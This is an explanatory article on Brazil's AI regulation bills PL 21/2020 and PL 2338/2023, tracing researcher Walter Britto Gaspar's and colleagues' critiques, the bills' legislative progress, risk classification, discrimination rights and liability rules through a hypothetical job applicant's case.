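# Walter Britto Gaspar on Brazil's AI regulation bills PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023

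## Gaspar, CTS-FGV and the two bills

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence, though its Congress has been working on one since February 2020. In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed PL 21/2020, a short bill made up mostly of general principles (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill). The Senate then had a group of legal experts draft a replacement, which became PL 2338/2023, a much longer bill in which duties increase with the harm that a use of AI could cause. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it is now before the Chamber.

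Walter Britto Gaspar is a researcher at the Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) in Rio de Janeiro, which belongs to the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private university and think tank. Gaspar was one of the academics who criticised the first bill, PL 21/2020, while it was still moving through Congress. Gaspar and colleagues at CTS-FGV found it vague, rushed and at odds with Brazil's existing data protection law. Some of the foundation's other research centres have also published notes on the AI bills, which do not represent the views of CTS-FGV or Gaspar.

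### What Gaspar has signed

Gaspar has written or co-written at least three longer pieces on Brazilian AI policy. The earliest, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Still Lacks a Strategy*, is a May 2021 CTS-FGV report he wrote with Yasmin Curzi, a colleague at the centre. It is about the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), a policy document the government had published a month earlier. The latest is a 2024 study of the country's AI plan.

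Gaspar's fullest treatment of either bill is a journal article he wrote with Curzi and Luca Belli, the law professor who heads CTS-FGV. *AI Regulation in Brazil* circulated as a preprint in 2022 (Belli, Gaspar and Curzi) and appeared in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2023 (Belli, Curzi and Gaspar). It discusses PL 21/2020. PL 2338/2023 did not exist when the preprint came out, so the article isn't evidence of what any of the three thinks of the later bill. Belli has also written on AI regulation without the other two, but those texts don't show Gaspar's views.

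The article starts from the Collingridge dilemma. Lawmakers can still steer a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to steer. Governments would normally expect to trade one difficulty against the other, but Belli and colleagues argue that Brazil was on course to suffer from both. They say its authorities made "very timid efforts" to find out what AI would do, then proposed a bill likely to have little effect on how AI develops. They call this "anti-Collingridge logic".

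They support the charge with three kinds of evidence. First, people who answered the public consultation on the EBIA supplied a good deal of material about the effects of AI, but the government gave it little consideration. Second, the government made limited and rather opaque use of the body it had set up to carry out the strategy, even though that body included a working group on legislation. Third, PL 21/2020 contradicted laws already in force, including consumer protection law and the data protection law's clauses on transparency and discrimination. The third carries more weight because it concerns the bill's text and can be checked against those laws, while the first two concern a ministry's handling of a strategy and are weak evidence of how deputies handled the bill.

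They worked from documents, reviewing the literature on AI governance in the United States, the European Union, China and Brazil, reading international guidelines and official records, and mapping who sat on the EBIA's governing committee. Their forecast that PL 21/2020 would have little effect therefore rests on a legal reading of the bill. The bill never took effect, so the forecast has not been tested.

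### The laws they measured it against

The data protection law, the LGPD (Law 13,709 of 2018), sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may process information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights over that information. A national authority, the ANPD, enforces it. Belli and colleagues date the law's full entry into force to August 2021, only a month before the Chamber passed PL 21/2020. That timing helps explain why they wanted legislators to learn from data protection before writing rules for AI.

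Their other main point of comparison was the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. The three authors worked from the draft, which they describe as sorting uses of AI into four levels: unacceptable uses, which the law would ban; high-risk uses; limited-risk uses; and minimal-risk uses, which need no extra precaution. The obligations depend on the level. The draft relied on both checks before a product reaches the market and supervision afterwards, with at least one responsible authority in each member state and a European board above them.

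### PL 21/2020 and the jurists' commission

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. In July 2021 the Chamber put it on a fast track, which lets the full house vote on a bill before its committees finish with it. Deputies passed it about two months later, in September.

The bill then went to the Senate. Belli and colleagues describe it in early 2022 as being on a fast track again and having absorbed earlier AI bills. If it had passed at that speed, Brazil would have had an AI law two years before the European Union. Instead, Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a text that could replace PL 21/2020 and two related bills. The commission worked from March to December 2022.

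Pacheco introduced the result under his own name in May 2023, as PL 2338/2023. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), therefore lists him as the sole author, although the bill was largely the commission's work.

### Nineteen months in the Senate

The Senate then created a temporary committee, the CTIA, to examine the jurists' report and related bills. The committee had up to 120 days, according to the mandate Senator Eduardo Gomes read out when he opened its seventh meeting on 19 October 2023 (transcript in Senado Federal, *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023).

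It took far longer. The Senate repeatedly extended the committee's term, and the committee voted on the bill more than 400 days after that seventh meeting. Senado Federal minutes of a later session show that members approved the records of their 22nd and 23rd meetings before turning to PL 2338/2023. The same minutes list the bill as "não terminativo", meaning that the full Senate would also have to vote on it.

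The final stage was quick by comparison. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) report that the CTIA approved a rewritten version of the bill on Thursday 5 December 2024 and that the full Senate was due to vote on Tuesday 10 December. Senators outside the committee therefore had five days, including a weekend, to review the committee's text, and the list of high-risk uses had changed during the final negotiations.

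The Senate passed the bill on 10 December by a symbolic vote, in which the presiding senator declares the result without calling the roll. The law firm TozziniFreire describes the approval as unanimous in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), but there is no roll call to confirm this, and the vote does not prove that every senator liked the text.

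### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber created a special committee for it in April, according to Transparência Brasil's *Open letter*, a call for more transparency and a larger role for civil society in the debate. The committee began work on 20 May. Brownpipe's company blog reported that the committee's members elected Luisa Canziani as chair without opposition, that Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right Progressistas party became rapporteur, and that the committee had ten plenary sessions to deliver an opinion. Canziani had been the Chamber's rapporteur for PL 21/2020 four years earlier.

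As rapporteur, Ribeiro has to write the opinion on which the committee votes, and can propose a new version of the whole text. If the Chamber changes the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which decides whether to accept the changes.

The committee took longer than its planned ten sessions, just as the Senate had taken longer than its 120 days. It was still hearing witnesses on 16 September 2025, in a session that two of the Chamber's legislative consultants summarised for its members (Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), *Informação Técnica*). On 8 December a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, reached the Chamber. Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* (2025), an entry in a database of technology legislation, describes it as setting up the SIA, the national system for governing AI that also appears in the Senate's text of PL 2338/2023. At the end of December, Baumert (2025), in *Consensus emerges on AI governance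 as Brazil closes the year*, wrote that Brazil had no AI law in force but had a clear roadmap, consisting of the two bills and Redata, a programme of incentives for data centres.

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, had agreed a timetable with Ribeiro, with the opinion due on 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full house on 27 May. TozziniFreire reports that both dates slipped. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported the same day in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. That makes sense, since senators could undo a Chamber version they disliked when it returned to them.

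By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general election. According to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), this left companies with no general AI law to plan around, but still facing strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign. On 21 August TozziniFreire reported that the bill was still waiting for Ribeiro's opinion and had no date for a vote, while the ANPD and sector regulators went ahead with their own AI rules.

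The delay has also given the rapporteur more work. By 1 October, the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to PL 2338/2023, so it is considering them together, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026). *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) notes that the bill would make AI developers pay rights holders, which is of interest to news publishers.

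The election is over, but the vote has still not taken place. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026) reviewed Ribeiro's record on technology in late November, when he was still the rapporteur. He had also been rapporteur for the Redata bill, whose tax breaks the government first estimated at 7.2 billion reais between 2026 and 2028. He had argued for looser rules on AI use and had visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. In the same article, Humberto Ribeiro, who directs the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accuses the deputy of trying to hollow out AI regulation. That is an opponent's reading, and the deputy's opinion on the bill would be better evidence than his travels. But his record gives some reason to expect that a Chamber version would require less of companies than the Senate's.

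In the first days of December 2026, the Chamber passed the digital markets bill, which is aimed at large technology companies and deals with competition between online platforms. Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* reports that Motta celebrated its passage on 3 December. That bill is separate from PL 2338/2023, which has been in the Chamber for more than twenty months, slightly longer than deputies took to pass PL 21/2020 after it was introduced. Neither house has voted on a version of PL 2338/2023 since the Senate passed its own in December 2024.

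## General principles or duties that grow with risk

PL 21/2020 is principle-based. This kind of law states general aims, such as transparency, and leaves regulators, courts and companies to work out the specific duties. PL 2338/2023 is risk-based, which means its duties grow with the potential harm.

If a spam filter makes a mistake, someone misses an email, but if a hospital triage system misjudges how urgently a patient needs care, the patient may die waiting. Under a principle-based law, the developers of both systems should be transparent and avoid discrimination, but the law doesn't specify what they should test or record. Under a risk-based law, the spam filter's developer would have few duties, while the triage system's developer would have to test the system, document how it works, make sure that staff can overrule it, and assess in advance whom it could harm.

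### The objection to PL 21/2020

PL 21/2020 has only ten articles. Belli and colleagues compared it with the draft EU AI Act, which had 85 articles, 89 recitals and several annexes. They called a light-touch approach "understandable" and credited the bill with essential mechanisms for transparency, but they found it terse or vague on key points, including how to assess risk.

Their main example is Article 1, which introduces principles for developing and applying AI in Brazil without distinguishing between the people and organisations it covers. They take the point from LAPIN, a Brazilian research group that criticised the bill in September 2021. They argue that because the article is so general, the law could burden small developers with excessive duties and still neglect uses that need a dedicated risk assessment, such as advanced AI in health, transport or the military.

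The worry about dangerous uses is the stronger half of this argument. A general principle doesn't require a hospital's supplier to test its software before patients depend on it. The worry about small developers is harder to reconcile with the article's forecast that the bill would have very little effect on AI. Vague duties could still hurt a small company that can't afford lawyers to interpret them, but the article includes no example of such a company.

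They also objected to the choice of principles. The bill's goals did not match those of the EBIA or the OECD's AI recommendations, even though the bill's documents cited the OECD as an inspiration. The bill left out, or treated only generically, aims such as digital inclusion, environmental conservation and the protection of children, and its drafters did not explain why. Such gaps matter more in a law based on principles, because it has few detailed rules to compensate for them.

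### The opposite problem in PL 5051/2019

General rules can also be too strict. PL 5051/2019, a bill by Senator Styvenson Valentim that the Senate considered together with PL 21/2020, would have made every automated decision subsidiary to a human one. Belli and colleagues objected that this ignored how much the risks of AI vary, and could impose a heavy obligation where a lighter one would be enough. Read literally, the bill would have required a human to oversee a spam filter's decision about each email.

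The same article of Valentim's bill allowed some flexibility by making the amount of supervision proportional to the risk to society. A spam filter might have needed only an occasional check. But the bill gave no guidance on how to measure the risk, and it exempted no category of systems from supervision. The authors therefore considered PL 21/2020 too lenient on dangerous systems and PL 5051/2019 too strict on harmless ones.

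### The case for a light first law

Supporters of a light law worry that Congress will regulate AI before understanding it. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) includes a report by Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, which records a similar concern from the Federal Court of Accounts, Brazil's public spending watchdog. The court had reviewed the AI bills while monitoring the EBIA. It warned that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation, and it favoured flexible rules that could keep up with the technology.

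According to Zanatta and Rielli, many companies in 2021 and 2022 wanted a law that set out principles but had no mechanisms for regulating risk. PL 21/2020 suited them because it left existing regulators to write rules for their own sectors. A good argument for that arrangement is that a health regulator knows more about triage than the drafters of a general AI law do, and can revise its rules without going back to Congress.

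However, some uses of AI span several sectors. Employers in every industry can buy software that screens job applicants, so it isn't obvious which sector regulator would write the rules for it. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, told Senate hearings that a federal law without specific rules for excessive and high risks would be ineffective. It also argued that risk-based rules can favour small businesses by requiring less of them. One of Data Privacy Brasil's directors contributed to the jurists' draft, so it is not a neutral observer. But the Court of Accounts' preference for flexibility isn't a decisive argument for general principles, because a regulator can also update a list of high-risk uses.

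Belli and colleagues accepted part of the case for a light law, but wanted something more specific than PL 21/2020. They noted that recent rules in the United States, the European Union and China had moved beyond general principles, and urged Brazilian legislators to learn from them, including from risk-based approaches. In the public consultation on the EBIA, which ran from December 2019 to March 2020, CTS-FGV had already proposed that a specialised regulator assess the risks that particular categories of AI pose to people's rights, and use those assessments to decide where to allow automated decisions. PL 2338/2023 takes a similar approach, but CTS-FGV made its proposal three years earlier, so it can't count as support for the bill's particular bans or categories.

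### How PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems

*Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) would require the developer of every AI system to carry out a preliminary assessment to classify the system's risk before putting it on the market or into service. For a general-purpose system, which people can use for many tasks, the developer would also have to include the intended uses in the assessment.

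Developers assess their own systems and have an obvious incentive to classify them as harmless. The bill therefore requires them to keep a record when they decide that a system is not high-risk. The authority in charge of the law can reclassify the system as high-risk, which makes all the high-risk duties apply, and can penalise a developer whose assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

The bill bans uses that pose "excessive risk". In the May 2023 text these are:

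- subliminal techniques that lead people to harm their own health or safety;
- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children or disabled people to the same effect;
- illegitimate or disproportionate social scoring by public bodies, in which a general score for someone's behaviour or personality affects their access to services.

Pacheco's text has separate rules for remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in the street. Police could use it continuously in public places only if a specific federal law allowed it and a judge authorised it. Even then, they could use it only to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, to find victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress.

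The 14 entries on the high-risk list cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, the courts, self-driving vehicles, health care, biometric identification, border control and three kinds of criminal or administrative investigation. A hospital triage system would count as a health application. A spam filter is not on the list, but its developer would still have to complete the preliminary assessment and meet basic requirements on transparency, data and security. These duties would be a real burden for a very small company, although the authority could set different conditions for small firms and start-ups.

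The authority can add uses to both the banned and the high-risk lists. It has to consult the relevant sector regulator and the public, hold hearings and analyse the likely impact. It also has to show that the use meets at least one of nine criteria, which include large-scale deployment, harm that is hard to reverse, low transparency and effects on a vulnerable group. This would allow the law to cover new uses as they appear, but because a use has to meet only one criterion, a cautious authority could justify a very long list.

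Pacheco's bill requires companies that develop or operate high-risk systems to document them, log their operation automatically, test their reliability and take steps against bias. The people who supervise a system must be able to ignore or reverse its results, or stop it. These detailed supervision requirements apply to high-risk systems, so the bill largely avoids the problem that Belli and colleagues saw in PL 5051/2019.

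### The impact assessment

A high-risk classification also requires an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the harm a system could do and how to prevent it. Pacheco's text sets out four stages: preparing, identifying the risks, reducing them, and monitoring the results. The assessors must have technical, scientific and legal knowledge and be able to work independently. The authority decides when a company must use outside assessors.

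For the triage system, they would have to record its benefits and foreseeable risks, how likely and how serious each kind of harm is, and how many patients it could affect. They would also have to describe the system's logic, report the test results, especially any sign of discrimination, and justify any remaining risk. Where the harm could be irreversible, they would have to consider a possible danger to patients even if the evidence for it was incomplete or speculative.

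The company would repeat the assessment throughout the system's life, consulting the people affected, and would publish the conclusions, except for trade secrets. If the hospital were public and could not substantially remove or reduce the risks, it would have to stop using the system. PL 21/2020 had nothing this specific, and these duties are PL 2338/2023's clearest response to the complaint that the earlier bill was vague about risk.

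### What the Senate changed

The bill the Senate passed in December 2024 still has excessive-risk and high-risk classes, according to BrazilCham's *Regulatory framework for artificial intelligence passes in Brazil’s Senate* (2025). But the CTIA changed much of the detail before sending the bill to the full Senate.

According to DataGuidance (2024), a regulatory news service, the preliminary assessment became voluntary for all systems except general-purpose ones and generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. This spares the developer of a spam filter some paperwork, which partly addresses the concern about small companies. But a company selling a riskier product might have no record of why it thought the high-risk duties did not apply.

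Zanatta and Rielli report that the list of bans grew to include autonomous weapons, systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material, and systems that predict whether people will commit crimes from their personality or past behaviour. The May 2023 text had treated that kind of crime prediction as high-risk. The later high-risk list still includes administrative authorities' use of profiling to predict offences, so regulators or courts would have to decide where the ban ends. The committee also added exceptions to the limits on live biometric identification, allowing police to use it to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants.

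Several high-risk entries became narrower, as a comparison of Pacheco's text with Zanatta and Rielli's account of the committee's version shows:

| Use | May 2023 | 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Applications in health care, including aids to diagnosis and procedures | Aids to diagnosis and procedures that involve significant risks to physical and mental health |
| Biometrics | All biometric identification systems | Systems that aim to recognise emotions, but not those that only confirm identity |
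| Courts | Systems that help judges investigate facts and apply the law | The same systems where they put individual freedoms or democracy at risk, but not those for administrative work |
| Credit | Assessing people's ability to take on debt, or their credit rating | No separate entry |

A triage system would probably still qualify, either as a medical aid or under the entry for setting priorities in emergency services, but its developer would have more room to argue otherwise. Credit scoring might still count as controlling access to an essential private service, though a lender could dispute that too.

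The impact assessment also became less demanding. Companies could design their own method, as long as it covered the main risks and benefits for fundamental rights and the measures to reduce harm. The May 2023 text had required them to share the assessment of every high-risk system with the authority, but the committee left it to later regulations to specify when they must share it. At the request of the National Confederation of Industries, Gomes also removed workers' right to take part in these assessments. The conclusions would still be public, except for trade secrets.

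### Social media and the high-risk list

The May 2023 list did not include social media recommendation systems, which choose the posts that each user sees. A later version included them, but DataGuidance reports that the committee removed them on 5 December 2024. The original and final lists therefore both omit these systems, but the regulator's powers are quite different.

Under the original bill, the authority could have added recommendation systems later because they operate on a large scale. In late November 2024, the committee dropped "large-scale" from the criteria for high-risk AI, as DataGuidance reported. A week later, it removed risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for adding new uses. It also inserted an article allowing only a separate law to regulate AI recommendation and moderation where this could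 affect freedom of expression.

Gomes justified removing the criteria as a way to protect free expression. A regulator that had to decide whether a social media feed threatened political pluralism would come close to judging political speech, and one can reasonably argue that Congress should make such decisions. Zanatta and Rielli, who supported the bill overall, discuss these changes as possible setbacks. High-risk status would mainly have required platforms to test and document their systems and assess their potential harms, not to remove particular posts. Gomes's argument is therefore a better reason to drop the pluralism criterion than to exempt recommendation systems from the high-risk duties altogether.

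In 2022, Belli and two colleagues described another way to regulate recommendation systems, citing Chinese rules as an example of specific regulation. The rules, which took effect that March, require platforms to tell users what criteria their recommendations follow and to give them some choice. Belli and colleagues did not propose that Brazil copy the rules or treat recommendation systems as high-risk.

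### The European tiers and timetable

Like the EU AI Act, PL 2338/2023 would ban some uses of AI and apply most duties to a list of high-risk uses. The EU list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The EU Act also has a limited-risk level, which covers systems such as chatbots and mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Brazil's bill has no such level, but would give people a right to information about their interactions with AI whatever the risk.

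Under the adopted EU Act, developers of most listed high-risk systems check their own compliance before selling them. This is similar to Brazil's self-assessment, but the check is mandatory in the EU.

The EU also added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers must prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

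Brazil's committee partly moved in the other direction. It kept the preliminary assessment mandatory for general-purpose and generative systems, but Zanatta and Rielli report that it deleted developers' duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing generative AI commercially. A developer would still have to classify a generative system, but would no longer have that general duty to make it safer before selling it.

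The EU's high-risk rules have proved slow to put into practice. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for the duties on listed uses, such as triage, and August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies need to comply were not ready. Brazil's regulators would face similar work, since PL 2338/2023 also leaves them to settle many details of its impact assessments.

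## Rights, discrimination and liability for harm

Belli, Gaspar and Curzi argued that PL 21/2020 was too weak on discrimination, gave people too little information about how AI systems work, and left those harmed by AI with almost no chance of proving a claim for compensation.

A hypothetical example helps show how much these objections matter. A woman applies for an office job at a private logistics company in São Paulo that screens CVs with an outside supplier's software. The software learned from the company's past hiring decisions, and it marks down applicants from districts where most residents are Black. It rejects her before any recruiter sees her CV, and she receives only a two-line email.

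### Reducing discrimination or ruling it out

Article 6(IX) of the LGPD defines non-discrimination as the "impossibility of processing personal data for illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes". Under Article 5(III) of PL 21/2020, non-discrimination meant only reducing the possibility that people would use AI for such purposes. Belli and colleagues objected that the bill replaced a general prohibition with a duty to reduce discrimination. They added that some technologies, such as facial recognition, are particularly prone to bias.

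Rodrigues, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) at IRIS, a Brazilian non-profit that studies the internet, made a similar objection in *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a submission to the jurists' commission. They argued that the law should not, even implicitly, let providers escape the duty to avoid discriminatory uses. They also criticised the bill for ignoring the debate about algorithmic racism.

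The bill's wording was clearly weaker than the LGPD's, but it would not necessarily have made discrimination legal. Article 4(XV) listed harmonisation with the LGPD among the bill's foundations, and a 1995 law already bans discrimination in hiring. A judge could have read Article 5(III) as an extra duty to make misuse less likely. But if the bill had been enacted, a company accused of discrimination could have cited it as the newer, AI-specific law and argued that reducing the problem was enough.

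Gaspar translated the bill with Eduardo Mattos and Belli. Their English version, CyberBRICS's *Non-official Translation of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Bill, n. 21/2020*, has "illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes", almost the same phrase as in the LGPD. The Portuguese text the Chamber passed in 2021, copied in Câmara dos Deputados' *Estabelece fundamentos, princípios e diretrizes para o desenvolvimento e a aplicação* (2023), has a comma that changes the meaning to "discriminatory, unlawful or abusive purposes". The bill therefore covered more purposes than the translation suggests, but still required only mitigation.

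Neither provision fits the applicant's case well, because both concern discriminatory purposes and the logistics company may not have had one. Its software reproduced a pattern in old decisions. Article 5(IV) of PL 21/2020 did address this kind of bias, but it only recommended that developers and operators try to find and reduce biases that broke existing law. The distinction between discriminatory purpose and discriminatory effect matters more to her than the one between "mitigation" and "impossibility".

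### What the applicant can learn and contest

Article 20 of the LGPD gives people a right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing that affect their interests. They can also ask for clear and adequate information about the criteria behind the decision. Belli and colleagues note that Article 20 can be stronger than the equivalent rule in the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, because it covers any interest, while the GDPR requires a legal or similarly significant effect.

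PL 21/2020 would have given people information about a system's general criteria only if the system posed a considerable potential risk to fundamental rights. Belli and colleagues found no clear justification for this limit, and argued that it would considerably restrict the protection in Article 20. Their preprint once cites the limit as Article 6(V)(c) instead of Article 5(V)(c), but this doesn't affect their argument.

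Under the LGPD, the applicant could ask the company which criteria it used and request a review. But first she would have to suspect that software had rejected her. The review might not involve a person, because Brazil dropped that guarantee from the LGPD in 2019. If a recruiter had approved the software's list with a single click, the company could argue that the decision was not solely automated.

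The company could also withhold details as trade secrets, although the ANPD could then audit the system for discrimination. Even a company that wanted to cooperate might struggle to give "clear and adequate" information about a system that uses a vast number of variables. Belli and colleagues raise this problem, and noted in 2022 that the ANPD had issued no guidance on it.

PL 21/2020 would have added little to the rights of a job applicant rejected by software. It gave people a right to know when they were communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, but this would hardly cover uploading a CV. The applicant could have asked who was responsible for operating the software. She could probably also have learned its general criteria, because discrimination in hiring is a considerable risk to fundamental rights. But those criteria would not have explained her own rejection, and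 the bill gave her no right to contest it.

The bill's one advantage over Article 20 was that its right to information did not depend on the decision being solely automated, so it could have helped her even if a recruiter had approved the list. If the courts had applied both laws together, she would have been slightly better off. What Belli and colleagues feared would have happened only if the courts had treated the bill's narrower rule as a limit on the LGPD.

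### The impossible proof

Article 6(VI) of PL 21/2020 required public authorities to base liability rules for AI on fault, unless another law provided otherwise. Under fault-based liability, a victim must prove intent or negligence to receive compensation. Belli and colleagues argue that for most people harmed by AI this would be a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for an impossible burden of proof.

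The applicant would have to discover that software had rejected her and show that it had done so unlawfully. She would then have to work out what the supplier or the logistics company had done wrong and show that it led to her rejection. The companies would hold nearly all the evidence. Without other applicants' scores, she could not see that the software treated her district differently.

Belli and colleagues overstate one part of this burden. They say victims would have to prove that someone conceived a system, intentionally or by fault, to damage their interests. Proving negligence would be easier, since the applicant might only need to show that a careful employer would have checked the software for bias. But the bill gave companies a defence, because liability rules had to take account of reasonable efforts consistent with "best market practices". If few employers tested for bias, a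 company that had not tested could argue that it had followed normal practice.

After experts and civil society groups criticised the liability rule at public hearings, the Chamber added two exceptions, which Belli and colleagues acknowledge. Companies would be strictly liable to consumers, so consumers would have to prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. Public bodies and private providers of public services would be liable for damage their agents caused. The second exception mostly repeated existing law. The consumer organisation Idec (2024) points out in comments on a later bill that Brazil's constitution already makes these bodies strictly liable.

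The exceptions would have covered many likely victims of AI, such as bank customers and patients in public hospitals. They would not have helped the applicant, who was neither a customer of the logistics company nor using a public service. The objection to fault-based liability therefore still applies to her and to many other people whom private companies assess but who are not their customers.

Under strict liability, she would no longer have had to prove negligence, but she would still have had to show that the software's bias, and not a lack of experience, had cost her the job. Even the consumer exception limited each company's liability to its "effective participation" in the harm, so a victim might have had to work out how much of the blame belonged to the supplier and how much to the company using its software. The impossible-proof argument supports giving victims access to evidence,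 or making companies prove that they did nothing wrong, more than it supports strict liability.

The LGPD already partly provides for this. Under Article 42, a judge may reverse the burden of proof if a person's claim is plausible, if the person lacks the means to prove it, or if proving it would be excessively difficult. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a word for claims about personal data, including the applicant's. But the judge may decline to reverse the burden, and the applicant would still need some reason to sue.

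Belli and colleagues accepted that fault-based liability, rather than strict liability, could suit some cases. They wanted several sets of rules that took account of how people use a system, its risks and autonomy, each company's role in the harm, and the user's vulnerability. PL 5051/2019, the Senate bill on human supervision, would have made the supervisor liable. This simpler rule would have given victims someone to sue, but the supervisor might be a junior recruiter who couldn't afford to pay.

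### What PL 2338/2023 would give the applicant

When the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, it also archived PL 21/2020. It adopted the CTIA's text and changed only the wording of Article 44, according to the bill's record at Senado Federal. Zanatta and Rielli's description of the rights in the CTIA's text therefore also applies to the bill sent to the Chamber.

Under that bill, everyone affected by an AI system has a right to information about their interactions with it, including that it is automated. They also have a right to the correction of biases and to protection from unlawful or abusive discrimination, direct or indirect. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group. Marking down applicants by district could easily meet that definition, so the applicant would not have to show that the company meant to discriminate.

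But the definition became less favourable to the applicant in the Senate. The May 2023 text, available in English as AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), treated such a criterion as discriminatory unless it had a reasonable and legitimate justification. In the later version, the criterion must itself be abusive or unlawful. If the company said it preferred people with a short commute, it would have had to justify that preference under the earlier wording, whereas under the later wording the applicant might have to explain why the preference was abusive or unlawful.

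The bill lists recruitment software as high-risk, so the applicant would also have the right to ask for an explanation, to contest the result and request a review, and to have a person review the decision. These rights cover recommendations and predictions as well as decisions, so the company could not avoid them by having a recruiter approve the software's list. This is a clear improvement on Article 20 of the LGPD.

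The May 2023 text gave everyone affected by AI a right to an explanation, whatever the system's risk, and let people contest any decision that had relevant legal effects or significantly affected their interests. In *Complementação de Voto*, a report from late November 2024, Gomes limited the right to a human decision to high-risk systems. The applicant would lose nothing from this, but someone harmed by a system not on the high-risk list would have fewer rights.

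Other changes would also affect a job applicant, particularly those to the time limits. Pacheco's original bill gave companies 15 days to explain a decision, extendable once by another 15. The later version requires a "reasonable" time and leaves the details to the authority. An explanation is much less useful to the applicant if it arrives after someone else has taken the job. The explanation must be free and in simple language, but the company can leave out trade secrets.

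The company's duties also depend on the "state of the art", meaning what is technically possible at the time. If nobody could explain exactly why the software gave her a low score, she might receive only a rough account. Human review has a similar limit. In the original bill, a company could refuse it only by proving that review was impossible, and then had to find another effective way to reconsider the decision.

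Even if a recruiter reviews her application, the result may not change. When Gomes rejected an amendment about AI in the courts, he wrote that people can trust a system's results too much and fail to question them. A recruiter who sees the software's low score before reading her CV may well agree with it. The right would be more valuable if the reviewer had to assess the CV without seeing the score.

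The committee also removed a separate guarantee of human review for automated decisions that affect workers. Valente and Martins list the removal among the bill's setbacks in an article for the news site Brasil de Fato. The applicant would probably lose little, because the general right to human review already covers recruitment.

### Who would have to prove what

The liability rules in PL 2338/2023 mostly refer judges to existing law. Mulholland (2026) examines them in detail in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. Consumers would rely on the Consumer Protection Code, and most other victims on the Civil Code. When choosing between fault-based and strict liability, a judge would have to consider the system's autonomy and risk, who was involved, and whether another law already sets a rule for them.

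These criteria are close to those Belli and colleagues recommended in 2022, though they might not approve of how the bill uses them. The applicant could argue that the company should be strictly liable because the software was high-risk and made the decision alone. The Civil Code already allows strict liability for activities that by their nature endanger other people's rights, but she could not be sure before going to court that it would apply to her case.

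Article 37, the bill's most direct answer to the impossible-proof argument, would help her more. It requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage, or if the way the AI system works makes the case excessively difficult to prove, whereas the LGPD allows this but does not require it. The logistics company might therefore have to show that it rejected the applicant for a legitimate reason, using records that she could never have obtained.

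Mulholland, a law professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, considers the reversal an incomplete advance. The bill has no test for how hard a system must be to understand before the rule applies. Judges could therefore reach different answers, and victims who can afford technical experts might do better than those who can't. Idec had objected to an earlier draft, arguing that reversing the burden was not enough, partly because people struggle to notice the harm, and that liability should be strict.

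The jurists' commission had proposed making companies strictly liable for damage from high-risk and excessive-risk systems, in proportion to their part in it. For other systems, the company would have been presumed at fault and would have had to prove otherwise. Mulholland regards the Senate's move away from this scheme as a step backwards, partly because clear liability gives companies an incentive to assess risks and keep records before anything goes wrong.

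That is a good argument about incentives, but the applicant might not have been better off under the jurists' draft. It would have spared her from proving that the logistics company was negligent. For high-risk systems, however, the provisions Mulholland quotes did not expressly reverse the burden of proving what caused the damage. The reversal in the Senate's Article 37 covers all the requirements of liability, including causation. Since causation would be the hardest thing for her to prove, the Senate's version could be more useful to her. The best rule for victims would combine strict liability with the reversed burden.

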